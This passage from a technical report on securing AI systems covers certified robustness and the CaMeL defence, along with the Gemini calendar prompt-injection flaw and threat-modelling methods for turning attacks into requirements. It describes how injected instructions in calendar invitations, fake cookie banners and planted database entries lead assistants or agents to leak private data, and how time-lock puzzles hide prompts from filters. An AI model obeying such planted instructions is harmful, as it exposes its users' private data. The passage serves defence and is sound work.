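Each certificate also applies to only one image. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection, so a busy site could not certify every upload. A vote over only 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but it provides no radius, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can force more abstentions with alterations slightly smaller than the certified radius. The site would need a rule for abstentions, such as sending the image to a moderator.

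Many realistic alterations lie far outside the radius. Rotating a picture by a few degrees moves almost every pixel, but a person still sees the same scene. If the rotation changes a tenth of the colour values in a 224-by-224 image by a tenth of their range, the distance is about 12, more than ten times the radius in the example. Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages on which criminals had blurred and cropped logos, and a guarantee limited to a small Euclidean radius would not protect against that.

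Text has no colour values, so a guarantee for text needs another measure of change, such as the number of replaced words. An attacker who rewrites the sentence can replace all of them. Researchers have extended smoothing to other kinds of change, but each version protects only against the kind its designers chose. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists versions for other distances and for geometric changes to images, but notes that the technique was designed for classification. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies smoothing to the poisoning of training labels.

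### Certified accuracy since 2019

Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right and certifies at a given radius. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, therefore choose the noise separately for each image. One smoothed model selects the noise level, another classifies the image, and the certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. They compared this with a 2023 method that uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. The ImageNet results are:

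| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, best noise level for each radius | Noise removal, best noise level for each radius | Sun and colleagues, one system for all radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% | 48.0% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

Progress has been substantial at small radii and slight at large ones. About half of the photographs can now be certified at radius 1.0. The newest method spares operators from choosing a single noise level, though it does not have the best result at any radius in the table. The 2023 method certifies nothing at radius 2.0 when it uses the noise level that works best at 0.5 and 1.0. Certification is still slow. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, Sun and colleagues needed 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing.

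A certificate can also understate robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that, in every comparison, a smoothed intrusion detector withstood attacks more often than its certified accuracy implied, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because the attack test included only inputs that the detector had classified correctly, while certified accuracy counts errors and abstentions as failures. The attacks were also developed on a substitute model, so a stronger attacker might have narrowed the gap.

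### CaMeL's separation of plan and data

Proofs that a model is robust to any change within a given radius of an input are not useful for prompt injection, because nobody can define a useful radius for an email that contains one. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what the agent does, so it does not depend on a model resisting the injection. The idea comes from the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023.

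Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which the agent must find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, finds Bob's address and sends him the text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the messages where the privileged model cannot see them.
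3. A quarantined model reads the messages and extracts the address. It has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a security policy and allows or blocks the call.

If an attacker plants an instruction in the channel to delete the user's files, it will fail even if it completely fools the quarantined model, because the program has no step that deletes files. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address for Bob. The tags help here by showing that the address came from an untrusted channel, so a policy can refuse to send anything to that address.

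*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

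Later tests found a higher price. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on and off:

| Policies | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

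The completion rates are imprecise because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times, but the policies clearly made many tasks impossible. The policies seem to add little security here because the fixed plan already stops most attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a step that the plan for the user's task would never contain. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on the other 47, so the policies matter more than they appear to in the table.

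The fixed plan also limits which tasks an agent can complete. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information. It introduced 60 tasks that all require this, for example because a shop's checkout page requires the agent to log in first. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports from *AgentDyn*'s results that CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model tested. No attack succeeded either, but this is not evidence of security, since the agent completed nothing. *AutoDojo* adds that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tools, which also makes it harder to deploy.

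CaMeL can also waste work by running a long program before reaching a call that its policies block. Nikolaou and colleagues check the program before it runs. Their software converts the program into a finite set of states and searches every path for a violation, such as disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If the software finds one, the privileged model receives that path and rewrites the program. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

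### Attacks on the assumptions

Unlike a test result, a proof covers every attack within its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. An attacker therefore has to find a false assumption. The same applies to a design such as CaMeL, although its developers left proving it secure to later work. Researchers have found several ways around CaMeL's assumptions.

CaMeL trusts the user's request. Narisetty and colleagues repeat Willison's warning that someone can trick a user into pasting untrusted text into that request. The privileged model then processes the attacker's text as if the user had written it.

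The design also assumes that every path through the plan is acceptable. This is hard to ensure for agents that operate a computer through its screen, as Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found when they adapted CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The planner cannot see the screen, so it writes branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner that the agent must close. An attacker can put a fake cookie banner in an advertisement and lead the agent to a malicious site without adding a step to the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Their agent retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

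*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that branch steering succeeded in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary agent and in 89.5% against one with separate planning and reading models. The second agent lacked CaMeL's data policies, so the 89.5% figure does not measure the attack's success against CaMeL as designed. Such policies are hard to write for screen-based agents because the same click can open a tab or confirm a bank transfer.

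The COBRA design checks the web request that a click causes instead of the click itself. Before the agent sees any untrusted content, the planner fixes which sites, operations and values each branch may use. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in its designers' benchmark and kept 97% of the usefulness of the plain two-model agent. However, the designers also wrote the attacks, and they assumed an attacker who cannot inspect the plan or adapt to it. COBRA cannot control actions on the screen that cause no web request.

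Another assumption, that the user's request contains no untrusted data, fails when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL without data policies, and planted an instruction in its database. A coordinator got job applicants' details from a database agent and included a summary in its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

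Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, every hierarchy of such agents with an untrusted data source has this flaw. They repaired it by splitting each message between agents into instructions, which may not depend on any tool's output, and data, which the receiving planner cannot see. In 949 attacks on each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with the repair. Few of the benchmark's fixed attacks happened to exploit the flaw, so an evaluator who saw only the 0.2% rate would probably have accepted the unrepaired system.

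Running CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, and the repair lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so the losses may shrink as models improve.

Even a sound design can be undermined by faulty code. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can fail to track secrets. It tags a variable when the program changes it, but an unchanged variable can reveal just as much. For example, a program might mark a customer as rich and then remove the mark only if the bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the mark is unchanged and therefore untagged, so the program may email it to an outsider. CaMeL also drops the tag when a program inserts untrusted text into a longer string.

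Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They proved that secret data cannot influence public results and that untrusted data cannot influence trusted results, except through whether the program finishes or through exceptions that the program explicitly declares. A proof checker verified the theorems for the interpreter that runs the agent, which closes much of the gap between the design and its code.

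The Randori agent completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked it to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent's program had marked the file's contents as trustworthy through one of the permitted exceptions. Without exceptions the attack fails, but so do honest requests of the same kind, because they also require the agent to follow a file's instructions.

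These designs have had little adaptive testing so far. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent cut the average success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, with a success rate of 2.6%. They used only one handmade adaptive attack on a small model, so the result only slightly strengthens the case for such designs.

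### Limits of filters and of training

Theory can also show that a defence cannot work in general. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this for filters that screen prompts. The attacker hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which cannot be solved with much less than a known amount of computation. The attacker then encodes the puzzle in the word choices of a prompt that looks ordinary. A model with enough time solves the puzzle and obeys the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

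The proof needs three main assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe.
- The filter has much less computing time than the model. This is realistic, since operators want filters to be cheap.
- The model decodes such puzzles and obeys them. Ball and colleagues constructed a model for this purpose and concede that its behaviour is contrived.

They reply to the last concern by arguing that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. Still, the theorem that no fast filter can protect every possible model does not show that a particular filter fails on a particular product. The third assumption is less far-fetched now that a multi-step puzzle has been used to jailbreak GPT-OSS-120B, although that puzzle was not cryptographic.

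A second theorem covers output filters. For any model, there is another model and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can detect the harmful outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem applies only where harm is hard to judge, as in a complex business plan with a discriminatory effect. Neither theorem rules out defences that examine the model's internals.

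CaMeL avoids the problem for prompt injection because its interpreter checks where data came from and where it is going, without judging what the text means. These checks do not help against jailbreaks, because the attacker writes the request that CaMeL trusts.

The argument about training is simpler. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, treat safety training as a change in the probabilities of outputs that the original model could already produce. If P(y | x) is the original probability of output y after prompt x, the trained model has

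P′(y | x) = w(x, y) P(y | x) / Z(x),

where w is a positive weight and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A harmful output with a positive probability before training still has one afterwards, however small the weight. The conclusion depends on the assumption that training never sets a weight to zero. It also gives no lower limit on the probability, which could be so small that no attacker would ever see the output.

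Dutt and colleagues tried to measure such a limit by adding filters to real models and increasing the filters' budgets. In every case, the rate of harmful outputs fell and then levelled off above zero. But they identified harm by keywords, so false alarms alone could have kept the measured rate above zero. Under the theory, no one can guarantee that this kind of training has removed a behaviour entirely. The practical risk depends on how much an attacker can raise the remaining probability by choosing the prompt.

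## Turning evidence of attacks into written requirements

To act on reports, tests and proofs, developers have to turn them into security requirements. The published methods for doing so each cover part of the same procedure:

1. List the system's assets and the data flows between them.
2. Match each asset and flow to known attacks.
3. Set aside the attacks whose preconditions are absent.
4. Test the others on the system.
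5. Rate the attacks that succeed by the effort they take and the harm they do.
6. Write requirements that prevent the harm.
7. Trace each requirement to its evidence.

A flaw in Google's assistant Gemini, which became public in January 2026, shows what each step involves.

### The Gemini calendar flaw

Gemini can read its user's calendar and add events to it. The security company Miggo found a way to turn this against the user, which SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* and The Hacker News describe:

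1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in the event's description.
2. The victim later asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they have any meetings on Tuesday. To answer it, Gemini reads the victim's events, including the attacker's.
3. Gemini follows the instruction. It summarises the victim's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, and writes the summary into the description of a new event.
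4. Gemini gives the victim a harmless answer.
5. In many company calendars the attacker can see the new event, and so can read the summary.

Google has since fixed the flaw, as the OECD's incident record *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposes Private Calendar Data* (2026) also notes. Neither news report mentions a real victim, so in the ATLAS catalogue's terms the technique was "demonstrated" here, not "realized".

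Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, had already attacked Gemini through invitations, emails and shared documents. They made it delete events and open the windows of a flat with connected appliances. They also leaked the titles of six meetings by making the victim's phone open a web address that contained them. Google told them in June 2025 that it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that look for injections. Miggo's attack got the data out through the calendar itself instead of a web address.

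### Matching the system to known attacks

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, covers the first two steps. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights the attacker should not have). The analyst draws a diagram of the system's processes, data stores, data flows and outside entities, such as users, and then asks which of the six threats apply to each element.

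STRIDE predates most attacks on learned models, so an analyst may not know what "tampering" with a classifier could mean in practice. *A Threat Analysis Methodology for Security Requirements Elicitation* (Wilhjelm and Younis, 2020) therefore combines STRIDE with two Microsoft resources, a severity classification for AI flaws and a library of attacks on machine learning. Wilhjelm and Younis used STRIDE and a data flow diagram to list the threats to an example system, then ranked the threats with the classification and looked up countermeasures in the library. They wanted people who know the application but not the research to be able to follow the method together. Bcause they used only one example system, their work can show that the method is workable but not how many threats it misses.

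The result depends heavily on how analysts draw the diagram. Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, criticise Wilhjelm and Younis for listing only attacks on machine learning and for drawing the model as one process, without separating the application from the store that holds the model. Other analysts had drawn the model as an external entity. STRIDE assigns only spoofing and repudiation to external entities, so it did not prompt those analysts to consider whether someone could alter or steal the model.

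Jaal and Bahsi applied STRIDE to a healthcare system that a hospital runs itself. Their diagram has 39 elements, 14 of which are part of the machine learning system. They represented the model's storage as a data store, which brings tampering and disclosure back into the analysis. A library of attacks on models would have no entries for most of the other 25 elements, although an intruder could use them to reach the model.

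The boundary that analysts draw around the trusted parts of a system matters as much as its elements, because they leave out of their analysis any element that exchanges data only with others inside the boundary. A stranger may have written the text of an event in a user's calendar, since some settings let anyone's invitation appear there, as Nassi and colleagues point out. An analyst who trusted the whole account because it belongs to the user would have missed Miggo's attack.

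With the boundary between the invitation and the calendar, three of the six threats apply at once. The attacker gains the use of the victim's permissions (elevation of privilege), has an event created (tampering) and reads private meetings (information disclosure). An illustrative first list of candidate attacks on such an assistant might look like this:

| Known attack | Precondition | Is it present? | Next step |
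|---|---|---|---|
| Injection through an invitation | An outsider can put text into a calendar that the assistant reads | Yes, under some calendar settings | Test |
| Leak through a new event | The assistant can create events that other people see | Yes, in many companies | Test |
| Leak through a web address | The assistant can open the phone's browser | On Android phones | Test there |
| Injection computed from the model's gradients | The attacker has the model's parameters | No, Google keeps them secret | Set aside and record why |
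| Poisoning of training data | An outsider can write to data that the model learns from | Only the developer knows | Ask the developer |

### Preconditions and attack graphs

Setting attacks aside saves a great deal of testing, but the analyst needs to know exactly what each attack requires. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, broke a typical system into 15 components and listed the access and knowledge that 21 kinds of attack require. Some of their entries are:

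| Attack | Access required | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with computed gradients | Sending queries to the model | Everything about the model and its training |
| Evasion using only the model's verdicts | Sending queries and seeing the verdicts | The model's general task |
| Poisoning developed on a substitute model | Writing to the training data, sending queries and holding similar data | The general task and the statistical properties of the data |
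| Direct theft of the model | Reading the model file, after an ordinary break-in | None listed |

The first two attacks have the same goal. A company that keeps its parameters secret can set aside the first, but an attacker who can send queries can still try the second. An analyst should therefore set aside methods one at a time, and drop a goal only when every known method of reaching it is ruled out.

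Another attack can also supply a missing precondition. Jaal and Bahsi give the example of model extraction, which may need more queries than the system allows. An attacker who first gets past the limit by an ordinary break-in can then extract the model. Analysts can use attack graphs to find such combinations. Each node is something the attacker could control or know, and each link is a step that leads from one or more nodes to another.

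Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, a program that generates attack graphs from a description of each machine in a network: its software, running services and file permissions, and the other machines it can reach. The original program treats all files alike, so its graph shows an attack on training data only as a change to a file. The extension adds attacks on machine learning, so the graph can continue from the changed file to the model's decisions and whatever depends on them.

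Suppose the image-sharing site has a web server with a known flaw. The server can write to the folder of pictures that users have reported, and the site retrains its violence filter from that folder every week. These facts look minor individually, but together they form a path from the internet to a poisoned filter. An analyst who had ruled out poisoning because "outsiders cannot write to the training data" would have to consider it again. A simple requirement, that the server must not have permission to write to the folder, would cut this path in the graph.

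For the same reason, whenever an analyst rules out an attack, somebody has to keep the assumption behind that decision true. If the team rules out gradient attacks because the model's parameters are secret, "nobody outside the team can read the model file" becomes a security requirement.

A graph shows which paths exist but not how often a model will obey an injected instruction, so the evaluator still has to test every step that depends on a model's behaviour. The test should record how far each attempt gets. The calendar attack succeeds only if the instruction reaches the model, the model obeys it, and the attacker can see the new event. In a company whose calendars hide new events, an evaluator who recorded only whether the attacker could see the event would report no successes, even if the model obeyed every time.

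### Rating attacks by the effort they take

The effort needed for a successful attack ranges from an afternoon with a laptop to work in a laboratory. The evaluation manual of Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, measures this effort as "attack potential". Evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points. The last column gives an illustrative rating of the calendar attack.

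| Factor | Points | Calendar attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw, develop the attack and carry it out | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 17 for six months, 19 for longer | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical | 0 |
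| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke kinds | 0 |

An attack that scores up to 9 points requires Basic attack potential, 10 to 13 points Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more points more than High. A product that claims to resist Moderate attackers fails its evaluation if any attack with fewer than 20 points succeeds. The calendar attack scores 4 points, so a product vulnerable to it would fail at every level. Even if an expert had needed a month, the attack would score 10, and a product that claimed to resist Enhanced-Basic attackers would still fail.

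The scheme suits products on which an attack either works or doesn't. It calls for a step-by-step script that works on another copy of the product, but an attack on a learned model may work only once in fifty attempts. The manual leaves unlikely chance events out of its basic calculation, although an evaluator may cite them to justify a different rating. Retries could count as extra time, but a program can make 100 attempts well within a day, so they add no points. A model that follows injected instructions 2% of the time can therefore get the same rating as one that follows them 90% of the time.

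Adding up all the effort also obscures how easily someone can repeat an attack. If experts in several fields needed six months to develop a jailbreak, it would score at least 25 points, and a product that was open to it could pass at the highest level. Once somebody publishes the text, a layman can paste it in within a minute, and the score drops to zero. The manual states that freely available tools reduce the expertise an attacker needs, but a certificate issued the week before the text was published would be out of date.

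The smart card version of the method rates the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, objects that evaluators now use this version for products it was never meant for, because few other methods are established. This version concentrates on physical attacks, but the greatest danger for connected devices is a remote attack that scales to all of them. It is also poorly suited to attacks with several parts. In O'Donoghue's example, an attacker took over the protected part of a phone's processor by combining four flaws, each scoring only 6 to 8 points for the effort of finding it. O'Donoghue was writing about conventional software, but an assistant that millions of people use raises the same concern about scale. The presentation also lists agentic AI as a new topic in estimating an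 attacker's time, since a task that took a person a month may take an agent much less.

Nassi and colleagues used a similar rating for their attacks on Gemini, which they adapted from a standard for cars. They scored six factors from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack:

- 3 for equipment, because a laptop or a phone is enough
- 2 for expertise
- 3 for opportunity
- 2 for knowledge, because the attacker must have the victim's email address
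- 3 for preparation time
- 2 for the user's part, because the victim only has to ask about their calendar or email

The average is 2.5, which counts as "very likely". Stealing meeting data is rated as "severe" harm, so the combined risk is "very high". All the attacks except phishing got the same likelihood rating, so the ranking depended almost entirely on harm.

They then rated the attacks again, assuming the assistant had a set of defences they proposed, which differed from those Google deployed. The rating for the theft of meetings fell to "medium", because they judged that an attacker would now need an AI expert, a cluster of graphics processors, knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. Nobody had tested this judgement by attacking a system with those defences. Such a reduction should be treated as a hypothesis to test, because many defences failed once Nasr and colleagues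 adapted their attacks.

The Common Criteria manual states that its point values are not mathematically proven and tells evaluators to adjust them to the technology. For AI systems, these ratings are good enough for deciding which successful attack to deal with first, but are a poor basis for setting the limit in a requirement.

### Three requirements for the calendar

Once the attack has a high priority, the team has to decide what to forbid. A requirement could apply to the text that enters the calendar, the model's behaviour when it reads that text, or the data that leaves. The thresholds in the following examples are illustrative.

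The assistant must ignore any event whose description contains the text Miggo reported. Developers can meet this requirement within hours, and a tester can check it by replaying the text. Users lose almost nothing, since few legitimate invitations contain that exact text.

A reworded attack can get past a filter that blocks particular phrases. The developers could block a wider range of phrases, but Miggo's instruction looked like something a user might ask for. SecurityWeek reports that Miggo considered the wording harmless in itself, and that the harm came from the permissions with which Gemini carried out the instruction. A filter broad enough to block every request to summarise meetings in a new event would also block legitimate requests.

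An attack succeeds if content from an outsider causes the assistant to take an action that the user did not request. Attacks must not succeed in more than 2% of test cases. The attacker in the test knows the defences and may revise the text up to 200 times in each case.

This requirement covers rewording, because the tester rewords the attack too. It holds only against attackers no better than the one in the test.

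To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, the tester needs about 150 randomly chosen cases without a single successful attack, which can take up to 30,000 attempts. Even an assistant with a true rate of 1%, which meets the requirement, would pass this test only 22% of the time. The developers would have to run a larger test that allows a few successful attacks, or bring the true rate far below the limit.

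The defence can also make the assistant much less useful. Legitimate invitations often contain requests, such as booking a room or sending a document beforehand, that the user may want the assistant to handle. An assistant that treats every request in an event as suspicious will refuse some of these tasks. The security requirement therefore needs a second requirement alongside it, for example that the assistant must still complete 95% of the ordinary calendar tasks that it completed without the defence.

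No data from a private event may enter an event that other people can see unless the user has approved the text and the audience.

The wording of the attack does not matter if ordinary software enforces this requirement. If the rule exists only as an instruction to the model, an attacker can get the model to ignore it. When the calendar software enforces the rule, a tester can replace the model with a short program that always requests the forbidden event. This tests the worst thing any injection could make the model do, without any attack text. The tester does have to try every way the assistant can create, edit or share an event, and check that the model cannot give the approval itself.

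The software must also recognise private data after the model has summarised it in other words. A crude solution is to treat everything the assistant writes as private once it has read a private event. CaMeL's tags, which record where each value came from, would allow a finer distinction.

This protection requires users to confirm more actions. In a company where colleagues can see one another's calendars, the assistant would need approval for almost every event it creates after reading a private one, and people who see the same question all day stop reading it. Developers could avoid most of these questions by having the assistant create private events by default and ask only when the user wants to share one.

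| Requirement | Against a reworded attack | Cost in usefulness | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reported wording | Fails | Almost none, but high if the filter covers similar phrases | Replay the text |
| Limit triggered actions to 2% of cases | Holds against attackers no stronger than the tester | The assistant refuses some honest requests | 150 cases with up to 200 attempts each |
| Approval before private data becomes visible | Holds | More confirmations | Try every route, with a program in place of the model |

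The approval requirement gives the strongest protection against Miggo's attack and is much easier to check than the 2% limit. But it blocks only one route, and an attacker could still send data out through a web address, as Nassi and colleagues found. The security company Praetorian, quoted in The Hacker News, warns that any field, log, database entry or file an assistant can write to may become a way to leak data. A better requirement would therefore cover every route by which private calendar data could reach another person.

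Even that version would not stop an invitation from deleting the user's meetings, because deleting them sends no data out. The limit on triggered actions covers deletion, so the team needs both requirements. The wording of the reported attack is most useful as one of the stored attacks that developers replay after every change.

### The parts of a testable requirement

Two testers who read the same requirement should run much the same test and agree on whether the system passed. To make this possible, a requirement needs seven parts, which the table gives for the two requirements the team keeps. The thresholds are again illustrative.

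| Part | Limit on triggered actions | Approval before data becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The calendar and everything else that the assistant can change | The content of private events |
| Threat model | An outsider who can send invitations, knows the defences and can practise on an account of their own | The same outsider, with a model that obeys them completely |
| Forbidden outcome | The assistant takes an action that the user did not request | Private content appears in an event that somebody else can see, without the user's approval |
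| Measure | Share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeds | Number of routes that allow the outcome |
| Limit | 2%, as the upper end of a 95% confidence range | None |
| Number of attempts | Up to 200 in each of 150 cases | At least one for each route and sharing setting |
| Triggers for retesting | A new model, prompt, filter or tool; a newly published attack with the same preconditions; six months without a test | A new way to create or share events; a change to who can see them by default |

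If a part is missing, a developer can meet the requirement without making the system safer. For example, if the measure were the share of attempts that succeed, an attacker who broke each of the 150 cases on the 200th attempt would have a success rate of 0.5%, and the assistant would pass. Similarly, if the forbidden outcome were "the attacker reads private data", the assistant could pass because the test account had no private meetings in it.

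The triggers differ because the first requirement depends on the model's behavior and the second on the calendar software. A new model can change how often the assistant obeys an injection, even if the rest of the product is unchanged. It cannot weaken an approval step that the calendar software enforces, so the team does not have to repeat that test for every model. If the product gained a "share with team" button, the team would have to repeat the second test, though the first might be unaffected.

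STRIDE can help a team draft the forbidden outcomes, since each threat is the reverse of something the system should guarantee. *Requirements Cookbook* (2014), a chapter on turning threats into requirements, warns readers not to stop at the requirements from STRIDE. Legal duties, for example, add others.

The last step is to record the evidence for each requirement. Common Criteria evaluators already keep such a record for every vulnerability they find. It contains the vulnerability's source, the requirement the system failed to meet, a description, the points for each of the five factors, and whether anyone could exploit the flaw where the product will be used. Evaluators also record why they ruled out possible flaws, and list the flaws that could be exploited only by a stronger attacker than the product is claimed to resist. For an AI system, the record should also include the model version,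 the number of attempts, and the success rate.

In the calendar example, the approval requirement traces to Miggo's disclosure, the earlier leak through a web address, and the team's own test. If Google removed Gemini's ability to create events, the team could see from the record that the part about events was no longer needed. The 2% limit is not based on such evidence; someone decided that this much risk was acceptable. The record should name that person and give their reasons, so that nobody later assumes the figure came from evidence.

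### Design flaws that lists of attacks miss

Gary McGraw and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning think that security work on machine learning should begin with the design. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020), they divided a generic system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and identified 78 risks in the components and the system as a whole. Some are familiar attacks, such as adversarial examples and data poisoning. Others, such as overfitting and results that can't be reproduced, require no attacker. In *Threat Model Thursday*, Shostack (2020) welcomed the analysis as an important step towards a systematic approach to machine learning security.

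They object to starting from attacks because a list of attacks contains only what somebody has already tried. A team that works through the list may fix each entry and leave the design flaw that made the attacks possible. Two attacks involving Gemini's calendar support this objection. Nassi and colleagues got data out through a web address, and Miggo later got it out through a new calendar event. Both attacks depend on the same design, in which text from strangers reaches a model that can read private data and act with the user's permissions. Somebody reviewing that design could have asked about every way data could get out before either attack happened.

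*STRIDE AI An Approach to Identifying Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning Assets* makes a related criticism of Microsoft's guidance, which maps deliberate failures to attacks from the literature but does not define the security properties a system should have. A requirement has to state such a property, for example "no private data becomes visible without approval." If it only says "resist the calendar attack," the developer has to guess which property to protect.

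Known attacks are useful because they provide evidence and priorities. A team facing 78 risks cannot deal with all of them at once, and the list alone does not show which ones an attacker could exploit in its product. A manager might dismiss the risk that an assistant leaks data by creating an event, because an event does not look like a message. A working demonstration can show that the leak is possible. McGraw and colleagues also chose their ten most important risks, and put adversarial examples and data poisoning, two of the most thoroughly demonstrated attacks, at the top.

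The more burdensome a requirement is, the more evidence a team should demand before adopting it. Making the assistant's new events private by default is easy before release, so a plausible risk is reason enough to do it. An adaptive test with 30,000 attempts, or a redesign of a product that millions of people already use, is much easier to justify once someone has shown that the attack works.

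## What laws and standards require

For some products, the law limits when a team can leave a known attack unaddressed. The EU's AI Act names classes of attack that providers of certain AI systems must guard against. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) forbids companies from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, whatever the type of attack. Both laws state their goals in general terms and leave most of the technical detail to standards.

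### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest technical rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 15(5) requires these systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), evasion, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

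The first four are classes of attack that researchers had demonstrated years earlier. The Act does not define model flaws, so the term may come to cover attacks outside those four classes, possibly including prompt injection, which the article does not name. A regulator could also treat prompt injection as evasion, because the injected text is an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake.

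The article's phrase "unauthorised third parties" is similarly hard to apply. It clearly covers a stranger who sends a malicious calendar invitation, but it less clearly covers a customer who jailbreaks a product, because the customer is allowed to use it.

As adopted, the Act was to impose this duty on most high-risk systems from August 2026, and on those that are part of products covered by other EU safety rules from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers should check the Act's current text before relying on any of them. A calendar assistant or an image filter on a social site would probably not count as high-risk.

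Article 15(5) does not specify an attacker, a success rate or a number of attempts, so two testers could disagree on whether a system had passed.

### The draft standard prEN 18282

At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC are drafting prEN 18282, a standard intended to supply the missing detail and become a harmonised standard. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. prEN 18282 went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026 and can still change. As a draft, it does not give providers that presumption.

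The draft takes the provider through these steps:

1. Describe the system's circumstances, including its assets and how people will use it.
2. Identify the vulnerabilities that are specific to AI.
3. Identify the threats that could exploit them.
4. Determine which risks are relevant.
5. Choose measures for each class of attack.
6. Test the system and document the results.

For each of the five items in Article 15(5), the draft has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the problem. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, the attacks that vendors of AI assistants now deal with most often, but it covers generative AI in a single clause of only about a page, without these headings.

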